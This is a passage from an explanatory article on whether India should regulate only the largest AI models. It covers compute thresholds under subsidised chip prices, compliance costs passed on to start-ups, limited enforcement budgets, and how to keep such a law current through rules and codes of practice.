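### Would a law for the largest models avoid his objection?

A law limited to the largest models would avoid most of it, because few small companies train them, but the details of the limit matter. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so reaching the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 calculations takes about 7 million chip-hours. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for developing AI, Indian developers can rent chips for less than 65 rupees an hour, compared with more than 200 rupees elsewhere. At the subsidised price, 7 million hours cost about 450 million rupees, or roughly $5 million.

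The Mission has selected twelve proposals for building foundation models, several of them from start-ups. If India copied the EU's threshold, its subsidies could bring a small company under a law meant for very large ones. Parliament could prevent this with a higher threshold, or with a second test based on turnover or number of users.

Small companies might also pay indirectly, since many build their products on a large company's model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider earns €1 billion a year in India and spends €10 million a year complying with an Indian law. It could recover the whole cost by raising its prices there by 1%. A start-up that spends €50,000 a year on access to the model would then pay €500 more, far less than the cost of running its own compliance programme. A more serious danger is that a provider with little Indian revenue would withhold its best model from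 India, or use its contracts to push its legal duties onto customers. The parliamentary committee listed growing dependence on outside suppliers and market concentration among the problems of adopting AI. A start-up with only two or three possible suppliers can't easily refuse contracts that shift these duties, so the law would have to forbid large developers from transferring their main duties by contract.

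Enforcement is a harder problem. The IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget is about 104 billion rupees, of which about 205 million, or 0.2%, is for "Safe & Trusted AI". About 95 times as much is for financing start-ups. This suggests that India has so far built little public expertise in testing models, although the safety money is for tools and research and so does not measure what a regulator would have to spend. A law for frontier models would apply to fewer companies than one covering every recruitment tool, so it would need fewer inspectors, but they would need rarer skills and would have to obtain evidence from foreign companies with far larger budgets. If they failed, Indian start-ups would bear some of the indirect costs and the public would gain little protection.

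The delay to the consultation paper supports the old argument that an AI law would quickly become outdated. If developments in advanced models can delay a paper that only asks for opinions, they could also overtake a statute with detailed technical standards. Krishnan told NDTV Profit in July that "the law has to keep pace with technology" and that designing such a law would take time.

This is a better argument against putting technical details in a statute than against having one. The IT Act is 26 years old, yet its technology-neutral offences still apply to deepfakes. MeitY has also amended the 2021 rules under that Act four times, in October 2022, April 2023, October 2025 and February 2026. An AI law could likewise set lasting duties, such as testing a powerful model before release, and leave the choice of tests to rules or a code of practice. Frequent changes do create work, since someone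 has to read each new version and adapt the product. This is harder for a five-person start-up, where the founder may have to do it, than for a large company with lawyers.
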